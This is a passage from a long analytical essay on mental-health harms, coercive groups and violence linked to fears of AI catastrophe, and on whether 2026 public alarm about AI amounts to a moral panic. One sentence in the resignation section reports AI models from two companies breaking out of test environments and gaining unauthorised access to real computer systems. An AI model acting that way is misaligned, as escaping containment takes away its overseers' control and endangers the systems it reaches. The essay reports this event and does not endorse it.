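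150 × 3 × 0.00027 ≈ 0.12.

If there were five cases, that would be an ordinary number in a group of about 6,000 people. Young adults have higher rates than the whole population, and defining a group around known cases makes a cluster look more striking than it is. But these effects would have to be very large to explain five cases among a few hundred people, and Alexander and the man he blamed both accept that the cases were related.

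It is much harder to show that fear of AI caused the psychotic episodes. People who become psychotic build delusions from whatever is around them, such as God, the secret police or radio waves. Someone who had spent two years thinking about superintelligence might well have delusions about destroying the world even if drugs and lack of sleep had caused the illness. Taylor's case for MIRI's influence is stronger where she describes conditions that would strain most people, such as secrecy, guilt and a boss who also acts as an amateur therapist. A workplace could have all of these conditions even if nobody there expected the world to end.

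### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay presenting "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, which later prompted Garfinkel to argue against deferring to him. Yudkowsky's colleagues confirmed that his pessimism was real, although the title was a joke, as was an answer near the end that seemed to pass the essay off as an April Fool. Not all of MIRI's staff shared his pessimism. Of five researchers who had answered an internal survey about a year earlier, three put the chance of catastrophe at 70% or less.

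Yudkowsky asked readers to stop judging their work by whether it would save the world, because he thought almost nothing would. He wanted them to aim instead for humanity to die with more "dignity", which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. Each doubling of the odds adds one unit, so raising the chance of survival from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 counts for about as much as raising it from 1% to 2%, although the second adds ten times as much probability.

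The new measure makes no difference to someone choosing between two projects with known effects, because the one that adds more to the odds also adds more to the probability. It does change how the work feels, since a researcher who can raise the chance only from 0.1% to 0.2% has achieved almost nothing on the usual scale but a full unit on Yudkowsky's. He hoped this would let people keep working without believing comforting falsehoods. He also warned them against trying unethical schemes out of desperation, because these usually fail and leave everyone worse off.

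Readers reacted to Yudkowsky's post in very different ways. One replied with an obscenity and said that trying to die with dignity felt like giving up, whatever the odds. Another wrote that the post had brought them to tears, and asked whether MIRI could offer guidance on coping. A third expected it to cause some people psychological harm, but thought Yudkowsky was right to say what he believed. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* called the framing "demotivating and depressing". Its title comes from card games, where a losing player plays as if the few cards that could still win the game will turn up.

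The essay had the opposite effect on other readers. One said it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, because they now saw that no expert had the problem under control. Another said they had more energy and creativity once they stopped having to believe that things would turn out well.

Pinker thinks that people who keep hearing about doom will give up. These replies only partly support him, since some readers became discouraged while others started work. People who choose to comment are not a representative sample, and nobody checked what they did next. But several readers who found the essay depressing broadly accepted its estimate of the danger and objected to the attitude it recommended. The way people frame a risk may therefore affect them separately from how large they believe it is.

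### Belief, temperament or surroundings

Critics usually assume that the belief causes the distress, but anxious people may also be more likely to adopt the belief. Suppose one person in five is anxious, and anxious people are twice as likely as others to become convinced that AI will kill everyone. A third of believers will then be anxious even if the belief has never harmed anyone. The basilisk story may be an example, since one LessWrong user had the impression that the person it upset most was already prone to anxiety and obsession.

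The damage might instead come from the way some believers live. If your employer, housemates and closest friends all belong to one community, you can lose your home and your social life over a quarrel at work, and you have nobody outside to tell you that things have become strange. Most of Taylor's complaints are about this kind of harm. They would apply to few of the people who answered LessWrong's census, about two thirds of whom never went to meetups.

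Research on the general public can't yet separate these possibilities. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence* (Alkhalifah and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia online about six kinds of dread. It reported that 96% feared death in connection with AI, 93% feared condemnation and 92.7% felt anxious about meaninglessness. Figures this high probably reflect the questions more than AI. People fear death anyway, and the study had no comparison group answering the same questions about, say, climate change. A single survey also can't show whether thinking about AI made anyone more anxious.

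A better study would begin before people joined. Courses on AI safety often get more suitable applicants than they can take, so the organisers could choose among them by lottery. Every applicant would fill in standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, such as the GAD-7 and PHQ-9, when they applied and again six and twelve months later. They would also report their p(doom) and how many of their friends, housemates and colleagues belonged to the community.

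If anxious people are drawn to the subject, applicants should have worse mental health than similar people who never applied, and taking the course should make little difference. If the belief is harmful, people who won a place and became more worried about AI should get worse, even if they studied online and kept their old friends. If the surroundings are harmful, people who moved into group houses and community jobs should decline more than equally pessimistic people who stayed away. The last comparison would be the weakest, because nobody would assign housing by lottery and people who move to Berkeley may differ in other ways.

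The study need not be very large. Scores on the GAD-7 run from 0 to 21, with a typical spread (a standard deviation) of about 5 points. Detecting an average difference of 2 points, with the usual 80% chance of finding it if it is there, takes about

16 × (5 ÷ 2)² = 100

people in each group. That would be enough to find a moderate rise in ordinary anxiety. It would not show anything about psychosis, which is so rare that researchers would have to follow many thousands of people.

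### When distress fits the danger

The community's main reply is that distress can be a reasonable response to bad news. A patient who learns that a tumour is probably fatal will be miserable, and nobody takes that as evidence against the diagnosis. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. 59% were very or extremely worried, and more than 45% said their feelings about it interfered with their daily lives. Critics of AI doom who accept climate science can't consistently call this distress reasonable and treat similar distress about AI as a sign of delusion.

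This defence applies to worry and grief, which Arnold's Solstice was meant to help people face, but not to a researcher's fear that she will injure somebody if she moves, which keeps her lying still for days. Such fear would be useless even if Yudkowsky were right about everything. If the true risk is a hundredth of what members believe, much of the milder suffering is unnecessary too.

Members have written a lot of advice for one another. Soares has long urged people to "detach the grim-o-meter", meaning not to let their mood follow the state of the world, because a person can't work well while feeling as grim as the facts might justify. Others recommend letting yourself feel emotions that match the facts. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues, answering complaints about "Death with Dignity", said that each piece of advice suits some people and harms others, so readers should try several and keep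 what works. Outside MIRI, Rethink Wellbeing runs online groups that teach effective altruists techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, and the EA Mental Health Navigator helps people find a therapist.

One of Taylor's complaints was that around CFAR the person probing your mind might also be your friend or your boss, whereas people in ordinary therapy usually see a stranger. Seeing a therapist with no ties to the community would avoid that problem.

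## Groups that turned coercive or violent

*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an essay by Brennan published in the magazine Asterisk in August 2025, is about small groups in and around the rationalist community that damaged their members. The authorities link one of these groups, the Zizians, to six deaths, and critics treat the group as a warning of where fear of AI can lead. Brennan advises rationalists to keep their work, housing and therapy separate.

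Brennan, a rationalist, spoke to ten people who had been associated with such groups and to others who remembered the community's early years. Some were Brennan's former partners, and one was the father of Brennan's child's best friend. People who might have refused to talk to an outsider spoke frankly to Brennan, but being a member may also have led Brennan to judge the community kindly. By Brennan's count, the community has had perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some of which did no apparent harm.

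### Leverage Research

Leverage Research was an independent organisation whose projects ranged from writing about the whole of human history to launching a cryptocurrency. It worked extensively on Connection Theory, an attempt to explain how all of a person's goals and beliefs fit together. Researchers drew charts of people's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which someone firmly intends to tell the truth and then says what they "really" believe. A person briefly annoyed with their partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

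When Connection Theory proved incomplete, researchers at Leverage tried bodywork and alternative practices. They began to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many came to believe that the occult had real effects on the subconscious. Even deciding whose turn it was to pick up the groceries could mean working around a colleague's belief in magic. The group eventually split into factions that used occult rituals against each other.

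Brennan's interviewees did not blame any one person for this. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour "debugging" session might be unable to sleep because of panic attacks brought on by her own debugging. Researchers lived together and mostly dated each other, and Leverage provided their meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis, so anyone who left stood to lose almost all of that at once. Teams also kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier ones could not act as a check on the rest. Other rationalists unintentionally added to the isolation, because members who had to defend Leverage at every party went to fewer of them.

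Leverage shows how badly an idealistic workplace can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about the effects of fearing AI, because its central project was a theory of psychology.

### What Brennan blames

Brennan traces part of the problem to the Sequences' implicit promise that people can learn an art of thinking that will solve all their problems and let them help shape humanity's future. The promise appeals most to people whose lives are going badly, and they are disappointed to find a community of ordinary people with no special tricks. Some then look for a leader who seems to have the answers. Brennan does not think Yudkowsky wants that role, and says he has stayed out of community-building and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him.

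Rationalists also admire people who "take ideas seriously", meaning they act on everything a belief implies, and who will break rules to reach their goals. Both habits are dangerous in someone whose ideas are wrong, and more so in someone who took the ideas from another person. Jessica Taylor, whose account of MIRI and CFAR caused much dispute, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

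Isolation then removes the people who might point out a mistake. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader Brennan describes as an alleged rapist. When a follower objected to his behaviour, he would ask several others what they thought and send whichever one agreed with him to talk to the objector. If each of four followers had only a one in four chance of taking his side, he would still find at least one supporter

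1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%

of the time. The objector would hear from that supporter and never learn about the other three.

The belief that humanity's survival is at stake adds to the pressure. Most people can't get a job in AI safety, and someone who thinks that depression or procrastination is keeping them from preventing extinction will try almost anything to fix it. But the belief doesn't always do damage. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he joined Benton House, the first rationalist group house. He got himself out of bed by thinking that the future of the universe depended on his learning to program. He recovered, and now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities.

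Brennan thinks the damaging groups differed from Benton House mainly in how people spent their days. Residents of Benton House learned to drive, wrote posts and found jobs. People in the damaging groups described tense ten-hour conversations about each other's motives, including what someone had meant by eating the last chip. This explanation seems plausible, but the cause could also run the other way, since a group that is already falling apart has more to argue about. Brennan also chose these groups because they were known to have gone wrong. Testing the explanation would require looking for groups that held the same long conversations and came to no harm.

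### The Zizians

The Zizians are a loose circle around Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. Outsiders gave the group its name. ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) reports that LaSota avoids the name and denies that she and her friends formed a cult. The group appears to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI.

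LaSota soon turned against the institutions she had come to join. CFAR stopped inviting her to events after staff raised concerns about her. She and her associates accused CFAR and MIRI of discriminating against trans women, misusing donors' money and ignoring animal welfare. In 2019 police arrested her and several others at a protest against a CFAR event.

By 2022 some of the group were living in box trucks on land in Vallejo, California, that belonged to an elderly man named Curtis Lind. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) reports, based on court records, that one of the tenants asked Lind to help with a water leak two days before he was due to evict them for not paying rent. Three tenants then allegedly attacked him with knives and a sword. Lind shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian. Prosecutors charged the two surviving tenants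 with attempting to murder Lind and with murdering Borhanian, on the theory that their attack led to her death. A lawyer for one of them says his client is not guilty. The trial is due to begin in January 2027.

Lind, who was to be the only eyewitness at that trial, was stabbed to death on 17 January 2025. Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder, a data scientist, with his murder.

Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in Vermont. Prosecutors say that the driver, Teresa Youngblut, opened fire. Maland died, and another agent wounded Youngblut and killed her companion. Youngblut has pleaded not guilty and could face the death penalty. Her lawyers argue that there are reasons to doubt the official account of the shooting (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). A hearing in the case on 28 September was the first in more than a year (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll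 do it’*).

The other two people who died were Richard and Rita Zajko, who were shot at their home in Pennsylvania on New Year's Eve 2022. In June 2026 prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle with murdering them. The district attorney believes she had help but does not know from whom (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). Michelle denies any involvement and has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself.

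Courthouse News reports that LaSota has not been charged with any of the killings. Police arrested her in Maryland in February 2025 along with Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, and all three face state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) notes that Blank's lawyer has tried to distance him from the others. LaSota also faces a federal charge of having a gun while a fugitive and will represent herself in that case (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

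### Decision theory and a traffic stop

Brennan thinks the Zizians' beliefs led directly to the violence. In Brennan's account, they held an obscure version of decision theory that required them always to escalate when threatened.

The idea has a respectable origin in the argument that a reputation for fighting back can deter threats. Suppose that giving in to a threat costs you $100 and fighting back costs you $1,000. If 20 people threaten you each year and you always give in, you lose $2,000. If a reputation for fighting back reduces the threats to one a year, you lose only $1,000. But if your reputation doesn't reach those people or doesn't deter them, and all 20 still threaten you, you lose $20,000. An agent who pulls over a stranger's car doesn't know the driver's theory of threats, so he can't be deterred by it. A landlord who asks for unpaid rent isn't making the kind of threat that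 the theory is about.

Brennan admits that any account of how the group worked internally is speculative, because there are no former members to interview. Still, the belief may have mattered even without a leader to enforce it, since Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog.

The connection with AI is weaker. None of the four people members allegedly killed was involved in AI. They were a landlord, a border agent and a retired-age couple whose daughter had become estranged from them. Someone familiar with the Zizians told Brennan that the enormous stakes of AI made everything they did seem to matter, so a gunfight with police could feel about as important as an argument over the dishes. On this account, fear of AI made members feel they were at war, but it did not determine whom they allegedly killed.

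The Zizians were also enemies of the organisations that critics now associate them with. After his arrest, Snyder dictated a statement addressed to Yudkowsky, in which he said he had once been a follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying that a crime should not be rewarded with an audience.

### Threats against OpenAI

Two incidents at OpenAI have a clearer link to fear of AI. In November 2025 the company told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a report that a man had threatened to harm employees. He had co-founded Stop AI, a small group that had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in protest. Stop AI said he had assaulted a member who would not give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced non-violence. It expelled him and warned the police.

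In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of human extinction from AI and listed the names and addresses of people in the industry. If so, fear of AI was at least part of his motive. His lawyer said he had been in an acute mental health crisis, which could also be true.

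The man had posted in the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to developing more powerful AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that he had no role in the organisation. His posts suggest that he had found the community's arguments before the attack, though posting on an open server doesn't make someone part of an organised plot.

### Six deaths out of how many people?

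Whether four alleged killings is a high number for a community depends on the community's size. (The other two of the six deaths were members shot by Lind and by a border agent.) The American homicide rate in these years was roughly 5 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, a community of 20,000 would expect about four killings over the four years from 2022 to 2025.

| People counted as members | Expected killings at the national rate |
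|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 5,000 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 10 |

Nearly 6,000 people answered the 2025 survey of Scott Alexander's readers, and many more read him without answering surveys. Four killings may be no more than average for a community that includes all these readers, but four is far above average if the community includes only people with jobs or homes in it. Critics have to apply the same definition to the killers as to everyone else, so if reading LaSota's blog is enough to make Snyder a member, everyone who reads LessWrong should count too.

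The national average is also a lenient standard for educated professionals, who commit fewer murders than most people. The same few people are accused of several of the crimes, so the four killings are closer to one event than to four separate ones. Whether a small movement looks violent or safe can depend on whether it includes one such group.

Nobody has a comparable figure for coercion. To make a fair comparison, someone would have to count the damaging groups among, say, start-ups, meditation centres or new churches in the same region, and look for them equally hard. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". Unusual dysfunction, such as talk of demons in a workplace, attracts more journalists than ordinary bullying does.

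### Whether the stakes could justify violence

Even if violence is rare, critics can argue that the community's reasoning permits it. Many rationalists are consequentialists, who judge an action by its results. Several of Brennan's interviewees thought consequentialism was one of the riskier ideas to take seriously, and one said that "'something, something dead babies' justifies an awful lot". The calculation used to justify a donation to AI safety could also be used to justify a killing. If a killing lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, it would save 8,000 people alive today in expectation.

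Critics also point to Yudkowsky's March 2023 essay in TIME, in which he called for an international ban on large AI training runs and said that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and accept some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky replied that he meant force used by states to uphold a treaty, and that he opposed violence by individuals. This distinction is a normal one, since people can want the police to enforce tax law without wanting their neighbours to do it. But a frightened reader who accepts that the danger justifies a war may not care much whether states or individuals use the force.

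Yudkowsky rejects individual violence partly because he thinks it would fail. An attack on one executive would leave every other company still building AI, and would make it easier to dismiss everyone who worries about it as an extremist. The size of the stakes doesn't help the attacker here. Suppose the killing has a 40% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 60% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected result is

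(0.4 − 0.6) × 8,000 = −1,600 lives,

and larger stakes would only make it worse.

This reply is incomplete, because someone sure that an attack would work could ignore it. Yudkowsky gave a more general answer in 2008, in "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)". He argued that evolution has made people prone to believe that their own rule-breaking serves the common good. Someone who concludes that they must kill to save the world should therefore suspect their reasoning. He used the term "ethical injunctions" for rules against doing something even when you seem to have an excellent argument for doing it.

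Brennan wants the community to talk about such rules more. LaSota was an avid reader of LessWrong, so having the rules in the site's archive is not enough. Brennan also tells readers to distrust long, abstract arguments, particularly those concluding that it is all right to hurt people or that only one thing matters. Some members of the community believe that AI matters so much that nothing else does.

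Other movements hold beliefs with a similar logic. Millions of Americans believe that abortion kills hundreds of thousands of innocent people in their country every year. Since 1993, opponents of abortion have murdered at least 11 people in attacks on clinics and doctors. Almost no one who holds this belief has attacked anyone, but clinics still need guards because a few people have.

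## Whether public alarm about AI is a panic

Fear of AI catastrophe reached a large new audience in September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly explained why. Within a week, the heads of the biggest AI companies had backed slower development, and critics were calling the episode a panic. Polls that measure public fear of AI can't measure how dangerous it is.

### The resignation

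On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to AP's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), he expected superhuman systems that could "hack anything" and acquire real power, and he denied that his warning was a marketing stunt.

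In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. Coxon also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

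Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc reports that he also admitted that Anthropic, despite its efforts, did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger is as well placed as anyone to know this, so his admission deserves a lot of weight. His estimate of the chance of extinction, however, is a personal guess about something nobody has observed.

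AP reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts repeat views by the same person, so the number of readers was probably lower. The posts also came at a good time to be noticed, because during the summer OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

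On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that companies should deliberately slow the growth of AI's capabilities. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the warnings in support of a ban on superintelligence. But SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) notes that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Coxon brought the bill publicity but can't have inspired it. When asked on 11 September, President Trump said he wasn't worried about extinction and that his concern was failing to "win AI". He later called such fears a hoax.

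Newspapers and broadcasters covered the story for weeks. Vox ran an article titled "The week the AI freakout went mainstream". Coxon told the BBC that people building AI were "genuinely frightened" and that some colleagues had looked at property in the countryside.

### Who spread it

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted to build AGI, at first took the story largely at face value but had changed his mind by 15 September. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) called Coxon a long-time doomer who had joined the industry and then timed his departure, with the support of a network of effective altruists skilled at manipulating the media.

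Goertzel cites Coxon's past as evidence. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two EA funds. In 2022 he received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, according to one research group's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is now "online gossip", because the records no longer seem to be public. Coxon also told TIME that he hoped to do work like that of the group behind "AI 2027".

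If this is right, Coxon was worried about AI before he trained a large model. Many readers took him for an engineer whose own work had frightened him. His fear of catastrophe is weaker evidence that something alarming is happening where he worked if he already had it when he arrived.

The claim that there was a campaign, though, is an inference. Effective altruists have funded so much of AI safety that most people who resign over extinction risk will have some connection to them. Suppose 80% would have a connection without a campaign, and all of them would with one. Finding a connection then multiplies the odds of a campaign by only 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). Emails planning the announcement, or advance notice to journalists, would be much stronger evidence. Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fear is sincere.

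Wang (2026) made a broader version of the charge in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, published in The Stanford Review, a student newspaper. Wang traced links between effective altruism (EA) and two non-profits that helped organise a July open letter, in which more than a thousand AI company employees asked the government to help slow automated AI development. Page Hedley, who once proposed a coalition of laboratories at OpenAI and now helps lead one of the non-profits, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015 and spoke at an EA conference in 2016. These ties are real, but they concern the letter and don't explain how Coxon's posts spread.

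Tyler Johnston countered in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that people close to the AI industry were promoting the attacks on Coxon and his supporters. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identify dozens of accounts and sort their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Each spiked just after the resignation. Many of the busiest accounts belonged to or had ties with the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that oppose AI regulation.

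Johnston's counts show who posted and when. They don't establish that anyone coordinated the posts, because people who already disliked AI safety would all have had the same reason to complain in the week it dominated the news. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, and by a few on the left who think safety fears are hype. He searched for hostile posts, so his counts can't show what share of the public's reaction was hostile.

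Johnston grants that well-funded groups are trying hard to publicise AI risk, and little more than that has to be true for Goertzel's account to be right. A group can pass on a message it likes without having planned it. Coxon's posts had about 173 million views by 25 September. No organisation of a few thousand people could supply that many by itself, so others must have found the posts worth reading or sharing.

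### What the pollsters asked

Several polls asked Americans about extinction before and after the resignation, but their wording differed. In 2023, YouGov asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov asked again in late 2024, and MarketingProfs reports the answers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument. SmarterArticles summarises polls commissioned by Yahoo News and Politico. The newest figure in the table comes from the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September.

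| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned are you about AI ending the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, Nov.–Dec. 2024 | 1,110 adults | The same | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, Oct. 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is human extinction because of AI? | 27% likely |
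| Politico/Public First, 13–15 Sept. 2026 | 2,064 adults | How big is the risk that advanced AI will someday destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, Sept. 2026 | Adults nationally | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Differences in wording and samples can easily account for the ten-point gap between the 53% from October 2025 and the 63% from September 2026. Two polls taken before the resignation, both asking how likely extinction was, differ by 26 points. SmarterArticles says that the September week moved the numbers, but the ten-point gap isn't enough to show that Coxon's warning changed opinion.

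The wording matters because one person can give answers to these questions that look inconsistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might call that a moderate risk, say that extinction is unlikely, and be very concerned about it. This person would count as alarmed in the Politico and Quinnipiac polls but not in the other two, from 2025 and 2026. Asking how "concerned" people are is also ambiguous, because some will say how bad the outcome would be and others how much they worry about it given how likely they think it is.

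Comparisons are more useful when the question stays the same. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The comparison can't show how much of the rise came in September. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September, 53% expected more harm, little changed from March.

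The Pew Research Center has the longest series. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans in Pew's June 2026 survey were more concerned than excited about AI. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure as 52%, up from 37% in 2021. Among people under 30 it was 55%, the first majority in that age group. Much of this unease is about work. In the same survey, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *52% of Americans now more concerned than excited about AI*. People were growing more worried about AI well before Coxon resigned, and often about something other than extinction.

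An earlier YouGov poll of 1,287 adults in Britain found 75% concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29% were very concerned. In September 2026, after the week of warnings, YouGov published new results under the headline *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Since three quarters of people were already concerned, that share had little room to rise, and a change in the share who are very concerned would be better evidence of a panic.

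### Five tests for a moral panic

In *Moral Panics* (1994), the sociologists Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda listed five signs of a moral panic: concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility. The public's reaction to AI clearly shows concern, since most people say they are worried in nearly every poll that asks.

**Hostility** means that people blame an identifiable group for the threat, as British newspapers blamed the Mods and Rockers. For AI, the obvious candidates are the people who run AI companies, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in them. But the targets of moral panics are usually weak or marginal, and these companies are among the most powerful in the world. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that moral panic theory fits modern technological risks badly for similar reasons.

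Effective altruists fit the role better. A Pentagon account said that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House reposted it. Forlini's *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) reports that critics called the administration's attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the movement still faced accusations of cult-like behaviour in November. In the autumn of 2026, someone looking for a moral panic could find as much hostility in the alarm about doomers as in the alarm about AI.

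**Consensus** requires a large part of society, though not everyone, to agree that the threat is real and serious. The Politico poll comes close to showing this. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. About 17% of each candidate's voters were "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity.

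Harris and Trump voters agreed less about what to do, with 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supporting a pause in development. The parties were further apart in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. That gap could widen now that the president is calling the fear a hoax. Consensus would then probably weaken, even if the danger stayed the same.

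A reaction is a panic if it is out of proportion to the threat, which is often possible to check. In the 1980s, American campaigners claimed that strangers abducted 50,000 children a year, while the FBI was investigating fewer than a hundred such cases. The criminologist P. A. J. Waddington complained in 1986 that writers on moral panics rarely say what a proportionate reaction would be. That is much harder to say for AI, because nobody can look up the true number of AI catastrophes.

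The expected death toll from AI depends heavily on the estimated chance that it will kill everyone. About 340 million people live in the United States, so if that chance is *p* within a decade, the expected number of American deaths per year is roughly 340 million × *p* ÷ 10. Road accidents kill about 40,000 Americans a year.

| Chance of extinction per decade | Expected American deaths per year | Compared with road deaths |
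|---|---|---|
| 10% (the bottom of Hubinger's range) | 3.4 million | 85 times as many |
| 0.12% | About 40,000 | The same |
| 0.016% | About 5,300 | About an eighth |

The last row roughly matches the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment. Their median estimate was 0.12% by 2100, which is about 0.016% per decade if the risk is spread evenly and every catastrophe kills everyone. A country that worried about AI only as much as it worries about traffic would be worrying far too little on Hubinger's estimate and somewhat too much on the sceptics'. Whether the same public reaction is a panic or a serious underreaction therefore depends on a probability that the two sides still disagreed about after weeks of argument.

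Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested a few signs of disproportion that don't need an exact estimate. One is that alarm jumps while the danger stays the same. AI was hardly more dangerous on 9 September than on 7 September, yet polling by Blue Rose Research, which Johnston cites, suggests that the issue's prominence rose more in a week than in the previous year. That looks like a panic, but in that same week people also learned that the head of alignment science at a leading company thought the company had no plan. A sudden rise in attention can also make up for earlier neglect. In the poll that Jain describes, 25% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not rank it among their top two issues. Judged by their stated beliefs, these people were not alarmed enough, though some of them probably didn't mean their answer about extinction very seriously.

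**Volatility** means that the alarm flares up suddenly and often dies down again. The coverage certainly flared up, but Pew had already been recording a rise in concern for five years. It is harder to say whether the extra alarm lasted. In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a figure of 71% in May, but that poll was by a different pollster, so the difference doesn't establish a fall. The May poll does show that most people held this view months before Coxon resigned. If Politico or Quinnipiac repeats its September question in 2027, the result will show whether the fear lasted after the coverage faded.

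### What frightened people did

SmarterArticles argues that the warnings changed what people said but not what they did. In Yahoo's poll, most people expected AI to destroy humanity, but 85% of those who had used chatbots found them helpful. The largest protest specifically about AI safety drew around 300 people in London. AI was not among the sixteen subjects in Gallup's March 2026 survey of Americans' worries.

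The protest was in February and the Gallup survey in March, so neither can show how people reacted to warnings in September. Gallup also measured worry about only sixteen categories, so a subject missing from the list couldn't rank high. Jain's poll, in which 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues, is better evidence that AI was a low priority, but it too dates from before the resignation.

Whether someone uses a chatbot is also weak evidence of whether they fear AI. One customer's subscription makes almost no difference to whether a company builds a superintelligence, just as one driver's petrol barely affects the climate. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their concerns, which are mainly about privacy and trust. However, in King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (July 2026), 42% said they deliberately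 limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security.

People who fear catastrophe have more reason to change how they vote, which laws they support or where they work. Quinnipiac found that 86% favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four views on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These results don't support Steven Pinker's prediction that constant talk of doom makes people give up, though telling a pollster that you favour a law takes little effort. Police, courts and politicians were also largely responsible for the moral panic Cohen originally described, so officials' conduct may matter more than the public's.

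### The best case against the coverage

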